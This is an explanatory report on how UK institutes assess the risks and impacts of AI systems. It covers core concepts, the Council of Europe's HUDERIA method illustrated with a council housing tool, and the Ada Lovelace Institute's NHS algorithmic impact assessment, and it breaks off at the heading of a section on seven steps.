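# How UK research institutes assess the risks and impacts of AI

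## What it means to assess an AI system's risks and impacts, and who does so in the UK

Assessing an AI system's risks and impacts means finding out who the system could harm or help, how much and how likely this is, and deciding what to do about it. Organisations do this before they put a system into use, and careful ones do it again afterwards. Several UK research institutes have written methods for it, mainly the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Security Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. These institutes share a vocabulary, most of it older than AI, and borrow from the same handful of earlier practices. They apply them in different ways. For example, one institute brings patients together to discuss a medical project, while another tries to find out whether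 a chatbot can help with a cyberattack.

### Hazard, harm, risk and impact

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists read the most urgent first. Such software exists, but the figures here are invented. The hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 200 of them show something that needs treatment the same day. The software puts 10 of those 200 at the back of the queue. Eight of the ten patients come to no harm because a doctor notices their symptoms anyway. The other two are harmed because they are treated too late.

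A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In this example, the hazard is an urgent X-ray at the back of the queue, which happens ten times a year. The harm is the worse health that results for two of those ten patients. The hospital can reduce either number. Better software would put fewer urgent X-rays at the back of the queue. Requiring a radiologist to glance at every image within four hours would not change how often that happens, but it would reduce the number of patients harmed.

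Risk is a possible harm together with its severity and probability. Assessors often multiply severity by probability to get a single figure, the expected harm. This helps them rank a long list of risks, but it loses information. A fault that harms two patients every year and a fault with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of harming 200 both harm two patients a year on average, but most hospital boards would treat them differently. Severity depends on scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches, and for how long) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo it). For example, a collapsed lung may heal completely even if doctors find it six hours late, whereas finding a cancer a year late may do permanent harm.

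Impact is a broader term than risk and covers any effect of an AI system on people or institutions, good or bad, possible or actual. Here, the impacts include quicker treatment for the other 190 urgent patients, the change in the radiologists' working day, and any pattern in the errors. If eight of the ten misplaced X-rays belong to women, perhaps because the software learned mostly from images of men, the hospital has a discrimination problem that the yearly total does not show. An impact assessment is a documented process that identifies whom a system may affect and how, and sets out what someone will do about it. An algorithmic impact assessment, or AIA, applies this process to an algorithmic system and also aims to make its makers or users answerable for its effects on society.

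People in the field use "assessment", "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" loosely, but it is useful to distinguish them. An evaluation is a measurement. The developer (the organisation that builds the software) runs the software on 5,000 old X-rays with known diagnoses and counts the urgent ones it ranks too low. An assessment is a judgement about consequences. The hospital, which is the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), considers the error rate alongside what it knows about its own patients and staffing. It then decides whether two late treatments a year are acceptable in exchange for 190 quicker ones, which even an accurate measurement cannot settle.

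An audit is a check against a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether the developer kept the hazard log that the NHS requires for health software. Assurance means giving other people, such as patients, insurers or a regulator, grounds for confidence, and it can draw on evaluations, assessments and audits. In British policy, the word has come to cover a whole industry as well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, use it for an industry that runs from model evaluations to verification technologies. This broad usage can mislead, because a company may pay for an evaluation but keep the result private, which gives outsiders no new reason to trust the product.

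### Where the methods come from

The practice of reporting a project's likely effects before deciding whether to approve it comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969, federal agencies must publish a detailed statement of a major project's effects before they approve it. A European directive of 1985 brought the practice to Britain, where planning authorities apply it to projects such as motorways and power stations. The authority decides whether a project needs an assessment (screening) and which effects to study (scoping). The company behind the project then writes the report, the public comments, and the authority decides. It can still approve a harmful project. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the American act prohibits uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones. Impact assessment for AI is likewise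 meant to inform decisions without dictating them, and it shares the problem that the party who wants to build usually writes the report.

UK data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether that is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned, and list its precautions. If a high risk remains despite those precautions, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before it starts, and the regulator can forbid the processing. Many AI systems that score or sort people fall under this duty, so their deployers must already carry out some form of impact assessment. But the duty applies only to the handling of personal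 data, and an AI system can also endanger people whose data nobody has handled, for example if a chatbot helps someone make a poison. The organisation also does not have to publish its assessment.

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must also have "due regard" to the effects of their decisions on equality between people of different race, sex, age, disability and so on. They usually show that they did so with an equality impact assessment. In England the act does not require this document, only that public bodies consider the effects, which leaves a lot of room for box-ticking. Courts do sometimes examine whether a public body gave the effects proper consideration. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken the equality duty with its trial of live facial recognition, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased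 by race or sex. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased.

Canada was among the first countries to write an impact assessment specifically for algorithms. Since 2019, a federal directive has covered departments that automate administrative decisions, wholly or in part. Officials fill in a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and what is at stake for the people concerned. Each answer carries points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system on one of four levels: I (up to 25%), II (up to 50%), III (up to 75%) or IV (above 75%). A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions has its score reduced by only 15%. The level determines the department's duties. On levels I and II the system may decide by itself, while on levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The department also publishes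 its answers. The assessment is quick, cheap and comparable across departments, but it depends heavily on the candour of officials who may already want the system.

Safety engineering supplied the terms hazard and risk, and the idea that operators must show that their systems are safe enough. In the 1960s, engineers at the British chemicals firm ICI developed a way of checking a plant's design pipe by pipe, using prompts such as "no flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow", and noting what each deviation would cause. The duty to convince others of a system's safety spread after disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators be required to submit a safety case to a regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe enough, and an operator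 who cannot make that argument cannot operate. This approach is harder to apply to AI because a machine-learning model's inner workings come from training, so there is no design of them for a team to check step by step, as there is for a chemical plant.

### The institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK government, which funds it. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. It studies frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its best-known method is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially what someone could misuse. Its staff had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, a blog post by its then director (Beaumont, 2025). The institute says it has over 100 technical staff.

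AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, though none of the documents cited here gives the date of the transfer. It previously belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, responsibility for AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office". By 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, was referring to "the then" department in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced a change in the institute's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister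 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its website on 30 November. The page's footer still placed AISI in the old department, most likely because it was out of date.

The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, founded it in 2015, according to a 2026 job advertisement from the institute. It is largely publicly funded, and its chair spoke in 2025 of £100 million of core funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*. But it is outside government, and a minister, Lord Vallance, called it "an independent organisation" in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Its main contribution to risk assessment is the first draft of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method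 for assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

It is doubtful that the Turing would take on such work today. When Lord Vallance was asked about the possible closure of its public policy programme, whose two co-directors had just left, he confirmed that the institute was consulting on a smaller number of projects but did not say whether the programme would continue. In October 2025 the institute started a research programme on defence and national security, the environment, and health. Horton (2025), in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, described this as a major strategic shift.

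A review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, then supported going further in the same direction. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel found the science excellent but the value for money "not yet satisfactory", and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The institute also has a new chief executive, George Williamson, and in July 2026 it was advertising for a new chair. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), of 30 November, reports that a review found "positive progress". None of this directly endangers HUDERIA, because the method now belongs to the Council of Europe, though it does mean that the British institute with the most experience of rights-based assessment has turned its attention elsewhere.

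The Ada Lovelace Institute is independent of government. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 and remains its main funder. The institute studies the data and AI that the public encounters in hospitals, councils and police forces. It designed an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) for researchers and companies that want access to NHS medical images.

The Institute for the Future of Work, a charity that relies on grants, studies the software employers use to hire, schedule and monitor people. It uses a method called the Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

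The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and became an independent non-profit organisation in 2021. Most of its money comes from philanthropic donors. It studies frontier models more through analysis than testing, and has written influential proposals on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, that require a stated action. Cavanaugh and Camilleri include it in the "organic ecosystem" that emerged around AISI and the AI summit of 2023, although GovAI is five years older than both.

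The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is part of the University of York, which funds it jointly with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. Its researchers come from safety engineering and work mostly on AI in physical or clinical settings, such as vehicles, robots and medical devices. They are known for their guidance on writing safety cases for systems that contain machine learning.

### Three questions that separate the methods

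An assessment can examine a model, a system or a use. A model is the statistical product of training. A system is the model together with its data, interface and safeguards, and a use is that system at work in a particular place for a particular purpose. In the X-ray example, the error rate describes the model, and the four-hour rule is part of the system. Whether the rule holds on a Sunday night with one radiologist on duty is a fact about the use, and no laboratory test will reveal it. AISI focuses mainly on models, York on systems in their settings, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Institute for the Future of Work on how systems are used.

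The choice also determines who knows enough to do the assessment. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that customers will do with it, and a hospital using the model cannot examine how it works internally. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks.

UK institutes differ in whose interests they focus on when they assess AI. The Turing's method starts from people as holders of rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute's from patients and the public, and the Institute for the Future of Work's from workers. The AI Security Institute evaluates risks to national security and public safety, which in practice means risks to the whole population rather than to any particular group. A method designed around mass casualties will tend to miss a system that gives one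 group worse service, while one designed around that group may not cover rare catastrophes.

Once an AI system has been assessed, the developer can hold it back, the deployer can decline to buy it, a regulator can sometimes forbid it, and a person who has suffered harm can sometimes sue. The institutes themselves cannot order any of these parties to act. Even AISI, the only institute inside government, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the companies that build the most powerful systems, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This is only a request for now, though he also promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

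## Assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law

The Alan Turing Institute first drafted HUDERIA for the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance that public bodies and companies can use throughout an AI system's life, from the first plan until they switch it off.

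In the X-ray example, an assessor who starts from rights would ask who the two harmed patients are as well as how many others benefit, because a benefit to most patients does not excuse discrimination against a few. Democracy and the rule of law need separate attention because some harms have no obvious individual victim. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly misleading answers about an election, hardly any of them could show that it harmed them personally, but the answers may still damage the election.

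### From the Turing's proposal to the adopted text

The Council of Europe's first committee on AI, which worked from 2019 to 2021, had an outline of an impact assessment and asked the Alan Turing Institute to turn it into a working method. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is the resulting manual of more than 300 pages. The framework has four parts: a preliminary risk analysis, a process for involving the people concerned, the impact assessment itself, and an assurance case, which is like a safety case but also covers goals such as fairness.

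Teams would do the risk analysis on a digital form. They would answer about 70 questions, many of them with yes, no or unsure, and then rate the likelihood of 40 possible harms. The software would class each worrying answer as a moderate, major or prohibitive risk factor. For example, if a team answered that the system could disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, the software would class this as a major risk factor and direct the team to look at fairness and discrimination. A team that could not show a legal basis for its system would get a message beginning with the word "STOP", though it could carry on with the form. The software would then compile a report with a numerical risk index for each harm and instructions on what to do next.

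In *Introducing the HUDERIA*, Pak describes how the committee that took over the work split it into three parts in January 2023. A general duty to manage risks went into a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the UK has since signed. The other two parts were to be non-binding: a methodology that describes the process in general terms, and a model with detailed materials for carrying it out. The committee adopted the Methodology on 28 November 2024. A year later, it adopted the first part of the model, the resources for context-based risk analysis (COBRA), which the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved on 25 February 2026. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), published that April, puts both in one volume.

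The adopted text is much looser than the proposal. It still includes the question about vulnerable groups, for instance, but a yes no longer puts the system in any category. The text only invites assessors to "consider focusing upon" equality and discrimination. It omits the three classes of risk factor, the stop messages, the automatic report, the risk index and the assurance case. It also omits a recommendation that makers set up an oversight board for any system that could affect more than 100,000 people for a decade or longer and might endanger rights or democracy. The board was to include representatives of the people affected. Leslie and colleagues also wanted teams to consult experts and stakeholders even when a system looked low-risk, to confirm that it was. The Council of Europe now lets users decide whether to consult anyone, and they can also change the order of the elements or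 use only some of them.

In April 2026, the Council of Europe had yet to write the model's guidance on roles and responsibilities and all its detailed materials on stakeholder engagement: questions for deciding whose involvement matters most, options for involving people, and examples of how to do it. The April text therefore had dozens of detailed questions about risk factors but only two pages on how to talk to the people at risk. The Council planned to adopt the missing parts during 2026. The committee also considered a Resource D for COBRA but left it out for the time being, so the resources skip from C to E.

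### Context-based risk analysis

COBRA, the first of HUDERIA's four elements, has four steps: preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage. To illustrate these steps, suppose an English council has 8,000 households on its waiting list for social housing and 600 homes to let each year. Officers take months to rank the applications by hand under a published points scheme. A company offers the council an AI tool, trained on five years of the officers' decisions, that can rank every applicant overnight. Officers would then offer homes to the highest-ranked households.

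In preliminary scoping, the council writes down what the tool is for, how it works, what data it uses and how much control people have over its output. It lists the people the tool could affect, noting protected characteristics and anything else that makes them vulnerable. It also works out who is responsible for what. Much of this should already be in project documents such as the business case. The Council of Europe recommends a team with varied expertise, so the council might bring together a housing officer, a data analyst and an equality lawyer.

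The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. Leslie and colleagues took the idea from medicine and public health, where doctors consider a patient's age or postcode without assuming that the postcode causes illness. COBRA sorts risk factors by whether they arise in the application context, the design and development context, or the deployment context. Resources A, B and C contain questions about each.

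Resources A cover the application context, meaning the sector, existing law, the number of people a system could reach, past discrimination and environmental effects. Many questions come with examples. For reach, the Council of Europe gives a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees (small), a tool that sorts 10,000 job applicants a year (moderate), a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million people (large) and a digital identity scheme for more than 50 million (very large). The housing tool would count as moderate. The examples need some care, because the one for short-term effects could also have long-term effects. It is a housing office's chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices, and a tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer could lose their home, which can affect them for years.

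Resources B include questions about design and development, such as whether the data represent the people concerned, what was wrong with the system being replaced, and whether the model could discriminate through proxies. A proxy is seemingly harmless data that stands in for something sensitive. In the housing records, for example, several addresses within a year might indicate that someone has fled a violent partner. The Council of Europe also warns about repurposing, such as when face recognition software introduced to check people's identities is later used to pick out petty criminals at a concert. The local council might be tempted to use its housing tool to predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent.

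Resources C deal with deployment: privacy safeguards, staff training, misuse, and how close the system comes to making the decision. One entry describes an "illusory" sense of human oversight, where a person nominally supervises a system that performs most of the task. This could easily happen in the housing office, because an officer who makes about 12 offers a week from the top of a list has little reason to look as far down as row 3,000.

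To help map impacts, Resources E describes 17 areas of concern, including physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, children, democracy and the rule of law. Each entry gives examples of AI risks and the treaty articles that may apply. The entry on health and social protection, for instance, includes wrong decisions about who is eligible for benefits, which can have severe consequences and often affect people who are already vulnerable.

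Resources F match sectors to these areas, but the entries on housing show that they are not a complete checklist. The entry for "housing and social accommodation provision", under private-sector services, lists only three areas: physical and mental integrity, equality, and health and social protection. Housing also appears under public infrastructure, with eight areas, including privacy, property and children. A housing association that looked up only the private-sector entry would not be prompted to consider privacy, even though it holds the same medical letters as a council. Neither entry includes access to justice or the rule of law, although an applicant who is ranked too low will want somebody to review the decision. The Council of Europe calls the lists illustrative, so the team can add these areas if it identifies them itself.

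### Triage and the zero questions

The team initially estimates the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible impact. Suppose the council tries the tool on old applications and finds three problems.

| Possible impact | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have fled a violent partner rank too low because their records have gaps | Grave: some may have to stay in danger | About 15 of the 60 such households that apply each year | An officer can correct the rank in a day, but nobody can undo an injury | One in four for each such household |
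| Large families wait about two weeks longer | Slight | About 900 families | Mostly reversible | Likely |
| Applicants cannot find out why they rank where they do | Moderate in itself, but it hides the other two problems | All 8,000 households | The council can add explanations later, but it cannot take back homes it has let to others | Certain with the present design |

The four variables show what an overall accuracy figure would hide. The 15 households are only about 0.2% of the waiting list, but a quarter of the applicants who have fled violence. The Council of Europe calls this share the group's level of exposure. Reversibility depends on whether the council finds the mistake before it lets the next suitable home. If it does, it can correct the mistake at almost no cost; otherwise, the family has to wait for another home to become vacant.

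Probability is the likelihood that "a given adverse impact will occur", so the rating depends on how the team defines the impact. A particular household that has fled violence has a one-in-four chance of ranking too low. The chance that this happens to at least one such household in a year is close to 100%. The chance that someone then suffers violence is lower and much harder to estimate. The council could reasonably record the probability as "possible", "almost certain" or "unknown", depending on which of these impacts it is assessing.

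The team then has to combine the variables, and the method it picks can change the order of priority. Suppose each of the 15 households waits an extra 120 days. If the council adds up the delays, it gets 1,800 days for these households and 12,600 days for the 900 large families, so the slight problem looks seven times as bad as the grave one. The Council of Europe suggests that a scoring method may account for both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may account for wide and lasting effects. The Council leaves the choice between numbers, a risk matrix and written judgement to the authorities or the project team.

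In triage, the team decides what to do next. If the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or its effects would be insignificant, the team can stop the assessment. If the system is incompatible with respect for human rights, the team should abandon it. In all other cases the team continues the assessment, with more effort for higher risks. The council's tool belongs in this last group because it could harm people fleeing violence.

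At this stage the team also decides, for the first time, whether anyone should build or deploy the system at all. The Council of Europe provides six "zero questions" for this, which come down to the following:

- Is AI a suitable answer to the problem, or would existing tools and procedures do better, considering the risk that AI would add?
- How well will the system meet the deployer's needs and expectations?
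- How fairly will its effects fall on the different groups concerned?
- Are the data good and representative enough for the system to work safely and without harmful bias?
- Are there enough people and money to run the system properly and deal with its risks?
- In what settings might people use it, and how might they misuse it or stretch it beyond its purpose?

The question about existing procedures is probably the most useful one for the council. If the problem is that officers spend months chasing missing documents, the council could buy software that flags incomplete forms and keep ranking people by the published points. This would save much of the time and avoid most of the risk. The comparison can also favour AI. If officers working by hand already rank 20 of the 60 households too low, a tool that ranks 15 too low would be an improvement, though not necessarily good enough.

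Triage tests whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether the system is compatible with human rights. The zero questions are meant to help with the first test, but none of the six directly addresses whether the system would violate somebody's rights, regardless of how useful it might be. A team could answer them all conscientiously and still treat a violation as one more risk to weigh against the benefits.

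### Involving the people concerned

The second element is the stakeholder engagement process. A stakeholder is anyone who may affect the system or be affected by it. If the council decides to run the process, it follows five steps.

The assessment begins with a stakeholder analysis. The team identifies the groups concerned and compares their interests, rights, vulnerabilities and advantages. The Council of Europe recommends paying particular attention to people who are disproportionately at risk, who would suffer most if harmed, or who have little say in how the system works. For the housing list, these might be people fleeing violence, disabled applicants, and people who speak little English and fill in the form with a neighbour's help.

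The team then carries out a "positionality reflection", in which members consider how their education, work, social and economic position and personal characteristics affect what they notice and how well they understand the people concerned. For example, if everyone on the council's team has had a permanent address for twenty years, they may well read a gap in an applicant's address history as carelessness. The reflection helps applicants if the team then finds somebody who would read the gap differently, but not if it only writes a paragraph about its limitations. The Council of Europe suggests considering outside experts, for instance in human rights law.

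Next, the team sets objectives for the engagement. The council might want to learn about harms it has missed, to test a proposed remedy, or to let applicants help decide whether to use the tool. Different objectives call for different methods, and the method also has to suit the participants. An online survey would miss applicants without internet access, and a public meeting would be a bad way to hear from someone hiding from a former partner. The Council of Europe lists criteria for choosing a method, such as accessibility, clear information for participants, and a named person or department responsible for following up. Finally, the team carries out and documents the engagement.

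The order of these elements is a problem because the project team carries out COBRA largely from documents and its own knowledge, then uses the result to decide how much to involve other people. Those people are often the ones who could spot errors in the result. If nobody at the council realises that address gaps matter, the tool may look harmless at triage, leaving the council no reason to consult the applicants who could have explained the problem. The proposal by Leslie and colleagues partly guarded against this by requiring consultation even on low risks. A sensible council could do the same by talking to a domestic abuse charity before triage, since it is allowed to change the order.

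### Assessing, mitigating and reviewing

The third element, the risk and impact assessment, is a more thorough version of the mapping in COBRA, and the Council of Europe considers it particularly important for systems that pose significant risks. The team first works out how each impact could come about, looking for harms it has missed and using what it has learned from stakeholders. It then re-estimates the four variables with better information.

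The guidance on each variable consists mostly of further questions. For scale, the team asks who would suffer a harm most severely. For scope, it asks which groups are most exposed and whether effects could build up over time or together with other systems. Such combined effects matter a lot in housing, because if five neighbouring councils buy the same tool, a family that ranks too low in one area will probably rank too low in all five and have nowhere else to apply. For reversibility, the team asks how hard it would be to restore people to their earlier situation, which depends on the people as well as on the harm. A couple with savings can rent privately while the council corrects a mistake, but a single parent on benefits may not be able to.

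The fourth element is the mitigation plan. The team decides which impacts to deal with first, based on their severity and probability, and then chooses measures in a fixed order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The council could avoid the harm to people fleeing violence by removing address history from the tool's data, if tests show that this works. It could mitigate the harm by having an officer read every application that mentions violence, whatever its rank. It could restore a household that the tool had wrongly passed over by offering it the next suitable home. Compensation, such as paying for temporary accommodation, comes last because money cannot make up for every harm, and a deployer should not be able to plan on violating rights and paying for it afterwards.

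The plan should also cover access to remedy, meaning how people can challenge a decision and have mistakes corrected. The Council of Europe points out that people affected by opaque AI systems know far less than the organisations using them, and recommends giving these people clear and usable information. In the council's case, a letter telling an applicant only that "the system has assigned you rank 4,112" would not be enough. The applicant also needs to know which facts counted, how to correct them and who will review the case. Once the plan sets out the measures and who is responsible for them, the team can return to the zero questions with what it has learned. If the tool is only safe when officers check most of the rankings by hand, the council may have little reason to buy it.

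Iterative review continues for as long as the system is in use. The team should reassess the system when it changes, for example after the supplier updates the model, and when the conditions it is used in change. A new law on who qualifies for social housing, a redesigned application form or a sudden rise in private rents could each make the tool less accurate even if the tool itself stays the same. The Council of Europe recommends a plan for reassessment in every phase up to decommissioning, with more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly. It does not set an interval or specify how large a change must be to require a review.

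### How much discretion should assessors have?

The obvious objection is that a voluntary method with so many choices lets an assessor reach almost any answer. Suppose the council has already decided to buy the housing tool. It could call the harm to people fleeing violence unlikely because it affects 15 of 8,000 households. It could score the other problems by days of delay and call them insignificant. It could then stop at triage without having spoken to any applicants, and truthfully say that it had used HUDERIA. The recommendation to publish findings would not prevent this, because it applies only "where appropriate" and is part of the guidance on stakeholder engagement, which the council has skipped.

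ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that have published research on AI impact assessments, supported the plan for HUDERIA early on but warned that the Council of Europe would need to do a lot of work to develop and test a workable method. The COBRA resources are a substantial part of that work, but they mainly help people notice risks and hardly restrict what people conclude from them.

The defence is that states with different laws could not otherwise share a method. Pak says one of HUDERIA's three goals is to leave national authorities a "margin of appreciation", because they know their country's political, economic and social circumstances best. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation in the negotiations on the Framework Convention, made a similar argument about the treaty, speaking in a personal capacity at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework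 Convention on AI* (2025). Negotiators had about a year and a half and wanted to include countries outside Europe, so they settled on principles that each country could make more specific in its own way. By the time of the session, the signatories included the EU, the UK, the United States, Japan and Israel.

The example of housing gives this defence some support. The Council of Europe includes immigration status in its list of possible protected characteristics, but English law itself excludes some migrants from council waiting lists. A single international scoring rule would have to either ignore this exclusion or treat every English council as a violator. A small town may also lack the resources for a method that a ministry can manage, and participants in the session that Digital Watch recorded agreed that start-ups and municipalities need simpler tools.

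But this justifies only some of the discretion. Which rights apply and what remedies exist depend on national law, but a common severity scale and a requirement to record the reasons for stopping at triage do not. In May 2026 the European Commission's research department published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guidance note on assessing AI research that receives EU funding. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the note uses a four-level scale of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Under such a rule, the council could not offset the danger to 15 households with the convenience of thousands. The comparison is imperfect because researchers with EU funding work under one charter of rights, and the note is only advice too. Still, it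 shows that a method can set common levels of likelihood and severity without reducing rights to numbers.

Pak's defence also doesn't fully fit the text, because it argues for discretion for national authorities, who answer to voters and courts. The Council of Europe also lets project teams choose the triage method, and a project team usually wants its project to go ahead. A government that adopts HUDERIA could solve much of this problem by setting its own scale and requiring reasons for every decision to end an assessment early. Until one does, the result depends largely on the good faith of the assessors.

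The Council of Europe is inconsistent about what HUDERIA is for. The proposal by Leslie and colleagues was meant to help people comply with a binding legal framework. In *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025), the announcement of its first training course, the Council of Europe says that HUDERIA supports the implementation of the Framework Convention, but in the 2026 text it writes that HUDERIA "is not a means for implementing" the convention. A company that completes the whole process therefore cannot assume that it has met any legal duty.

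### Pilots and training

The Council of Europe tried out the method before adopting it. Pak reports that seven states volunteered and five of them supplied a specific AI system for a trial in June and early July 2024, but he gives no findings.

*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk, describes a pilot that Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran in 2024 and 2025. The ministry gave each company a mentor with legal expertise to help it through the process. The products included a video analytics platform, tools for people living with autism or recovering from trauma, a career planner, a fitness app, a program that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing publicly available intelligence. The companies asked for basic training in human rights, a way to check compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a risk is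 for different groups of people.

The request for examples is the most telling result because it comes from people who had tried the method with help from mentors. The text leaves the most room for interpretation in how to judge severity. Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that rights-based assessment, with enough support, becomes a "catalyst for better products". But they do not name a product that a company changed or dropped because of the pilot, or compare different teams' assessments of the same product. The pilot therefore shows that small companies can complete the process with a mentor's help, but not that their products became safer or that another team would have reached the same conclusions. Leslie and Klymchuk are also not independent, since Leslie is the lead author of the 2021 proposal and Klymchuk advises a deputy minister in Ukraine.

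Ukraine has continued to work with HUDERIA. In August 2025 the ministry added it to the expert help available in its AI sandbox, where companies can try out products with official guidance. The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes a further project meant to produce simplified assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with the evaluation. The Council calls this the first large-scale national use of HUDERIA.

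The Council of Europe says it trained about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and campaigners at the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025, and that a meeting with 20 to 25 technical experts followed. The Council's *HUDERIA Academy* explains that participants spend two days applying the method to a model case, which the Council develops with the Turing. In February 2026 experts met again to discuss how usable the COBRA resources are and what an online tool might look like. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to participants, and the Council's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) lists the topics they discussed but no conclusions.

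The latest version of the course is for local government, where someone might have to decide about a housing tool. fundsforNGOs, a website that advertises grants and training, posted the call for 40 participants from 20 local and regional authorities, with applications due by 15 July 2026. Each authority was to send one elected politician and one staff member.

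## Bringing affected people into the assessment: the Ada Lovelace Institute's method for health data

In HUDERIA, a project team decides whether to talk to the people its system could harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) for the NHS that would make this a requirement. Companies and researchers who wanted NHS scans to train or test an AI system would have to discuss the system with patients and members of the public, and a committee could then refuse them the scans. The scans were to come from the National Medical Imaging Platform, a database that the NHS AI Lab was then planning. The Lab was a government-funded programme to speed up the safe use of AI in health care. The Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) describes the method and the research behind it.

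### Four ways to examine an algorithm

Two years earlier, in *Examining the Black Box* (2020), the institute and the charity DataKind UK had distinguished four methods people might mean when they talk about assessing an algorithm. A bias audit tests a system for one kind of fault, such as worse results for women. In a regulatory inspection, a regulator or professional auditor checks whether the system complies with the law or another norm, which may require access to code, data and staff. An algorithmic risk assessment examines a system's possible effects on society before anyone uses it. An algorithmic impact evaluation studies its actual effects afterwards.

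A hospital could need all four for its X-ray software, because even a thorough bias audit would not show whether patients came to harm. The institute later argued, similarly, that evaluations alone cannot establish that a frontier model is safe. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* credits the two organisations with pointing out that people often confuse audits with impact assessments, although audits are narrower. The terms have since changed, and the AIA of 2022 mostly does what the institute called a risk assessment in 2020, because teams carry it out before their system is in use.

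### The research behind the method

The project began with the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of understanding (MoU) for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), an agreement with NHSX, then the health service's digital unit. The agreement dates from February 2021, during the discovery phase, when the NHS was still working out what the platform should do. The Department of Health and Social Care funded the work with a £66,000 grant. The researchers reviewed the literature, studied the Lab's documents and held 20 interviews with NHS staff, clinicians, outside experts and developers who might apply for the scans.

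The literature on algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) offered many principles but few procedures for applying them. Many scholars wanted affected people to take part, for instance, but hardly any explained who should invite them or what they should do. The only AIA the researchers found in use was Canada's questionnaire for government departments. It had about 60 questions at the time, and departments had published only a handful of completed assessments, with little information about what had changed as a result. The institute kept the questions and the practice of publishing assessments, and added a panel of patients and an outside judge.

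The interviews led the institute to change who would organise the public discussion. In an earlier design, applicants would have done it themselves. But small companies had trouble finding patients, and one interviewee asked, "Why would they want to talk to us?" The institute therefore gave the job to the NHS AI Lab.

Medical AI already had to pass several checks. The medicines regulator classifies medical devices by risk, mainly the risk to individual patients, and a data protection impact assessment deals with personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute intended its algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) to supplement these checks by covering what they left out, such as effects on whole groups of patients, and by making the results public.

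### The seven steps

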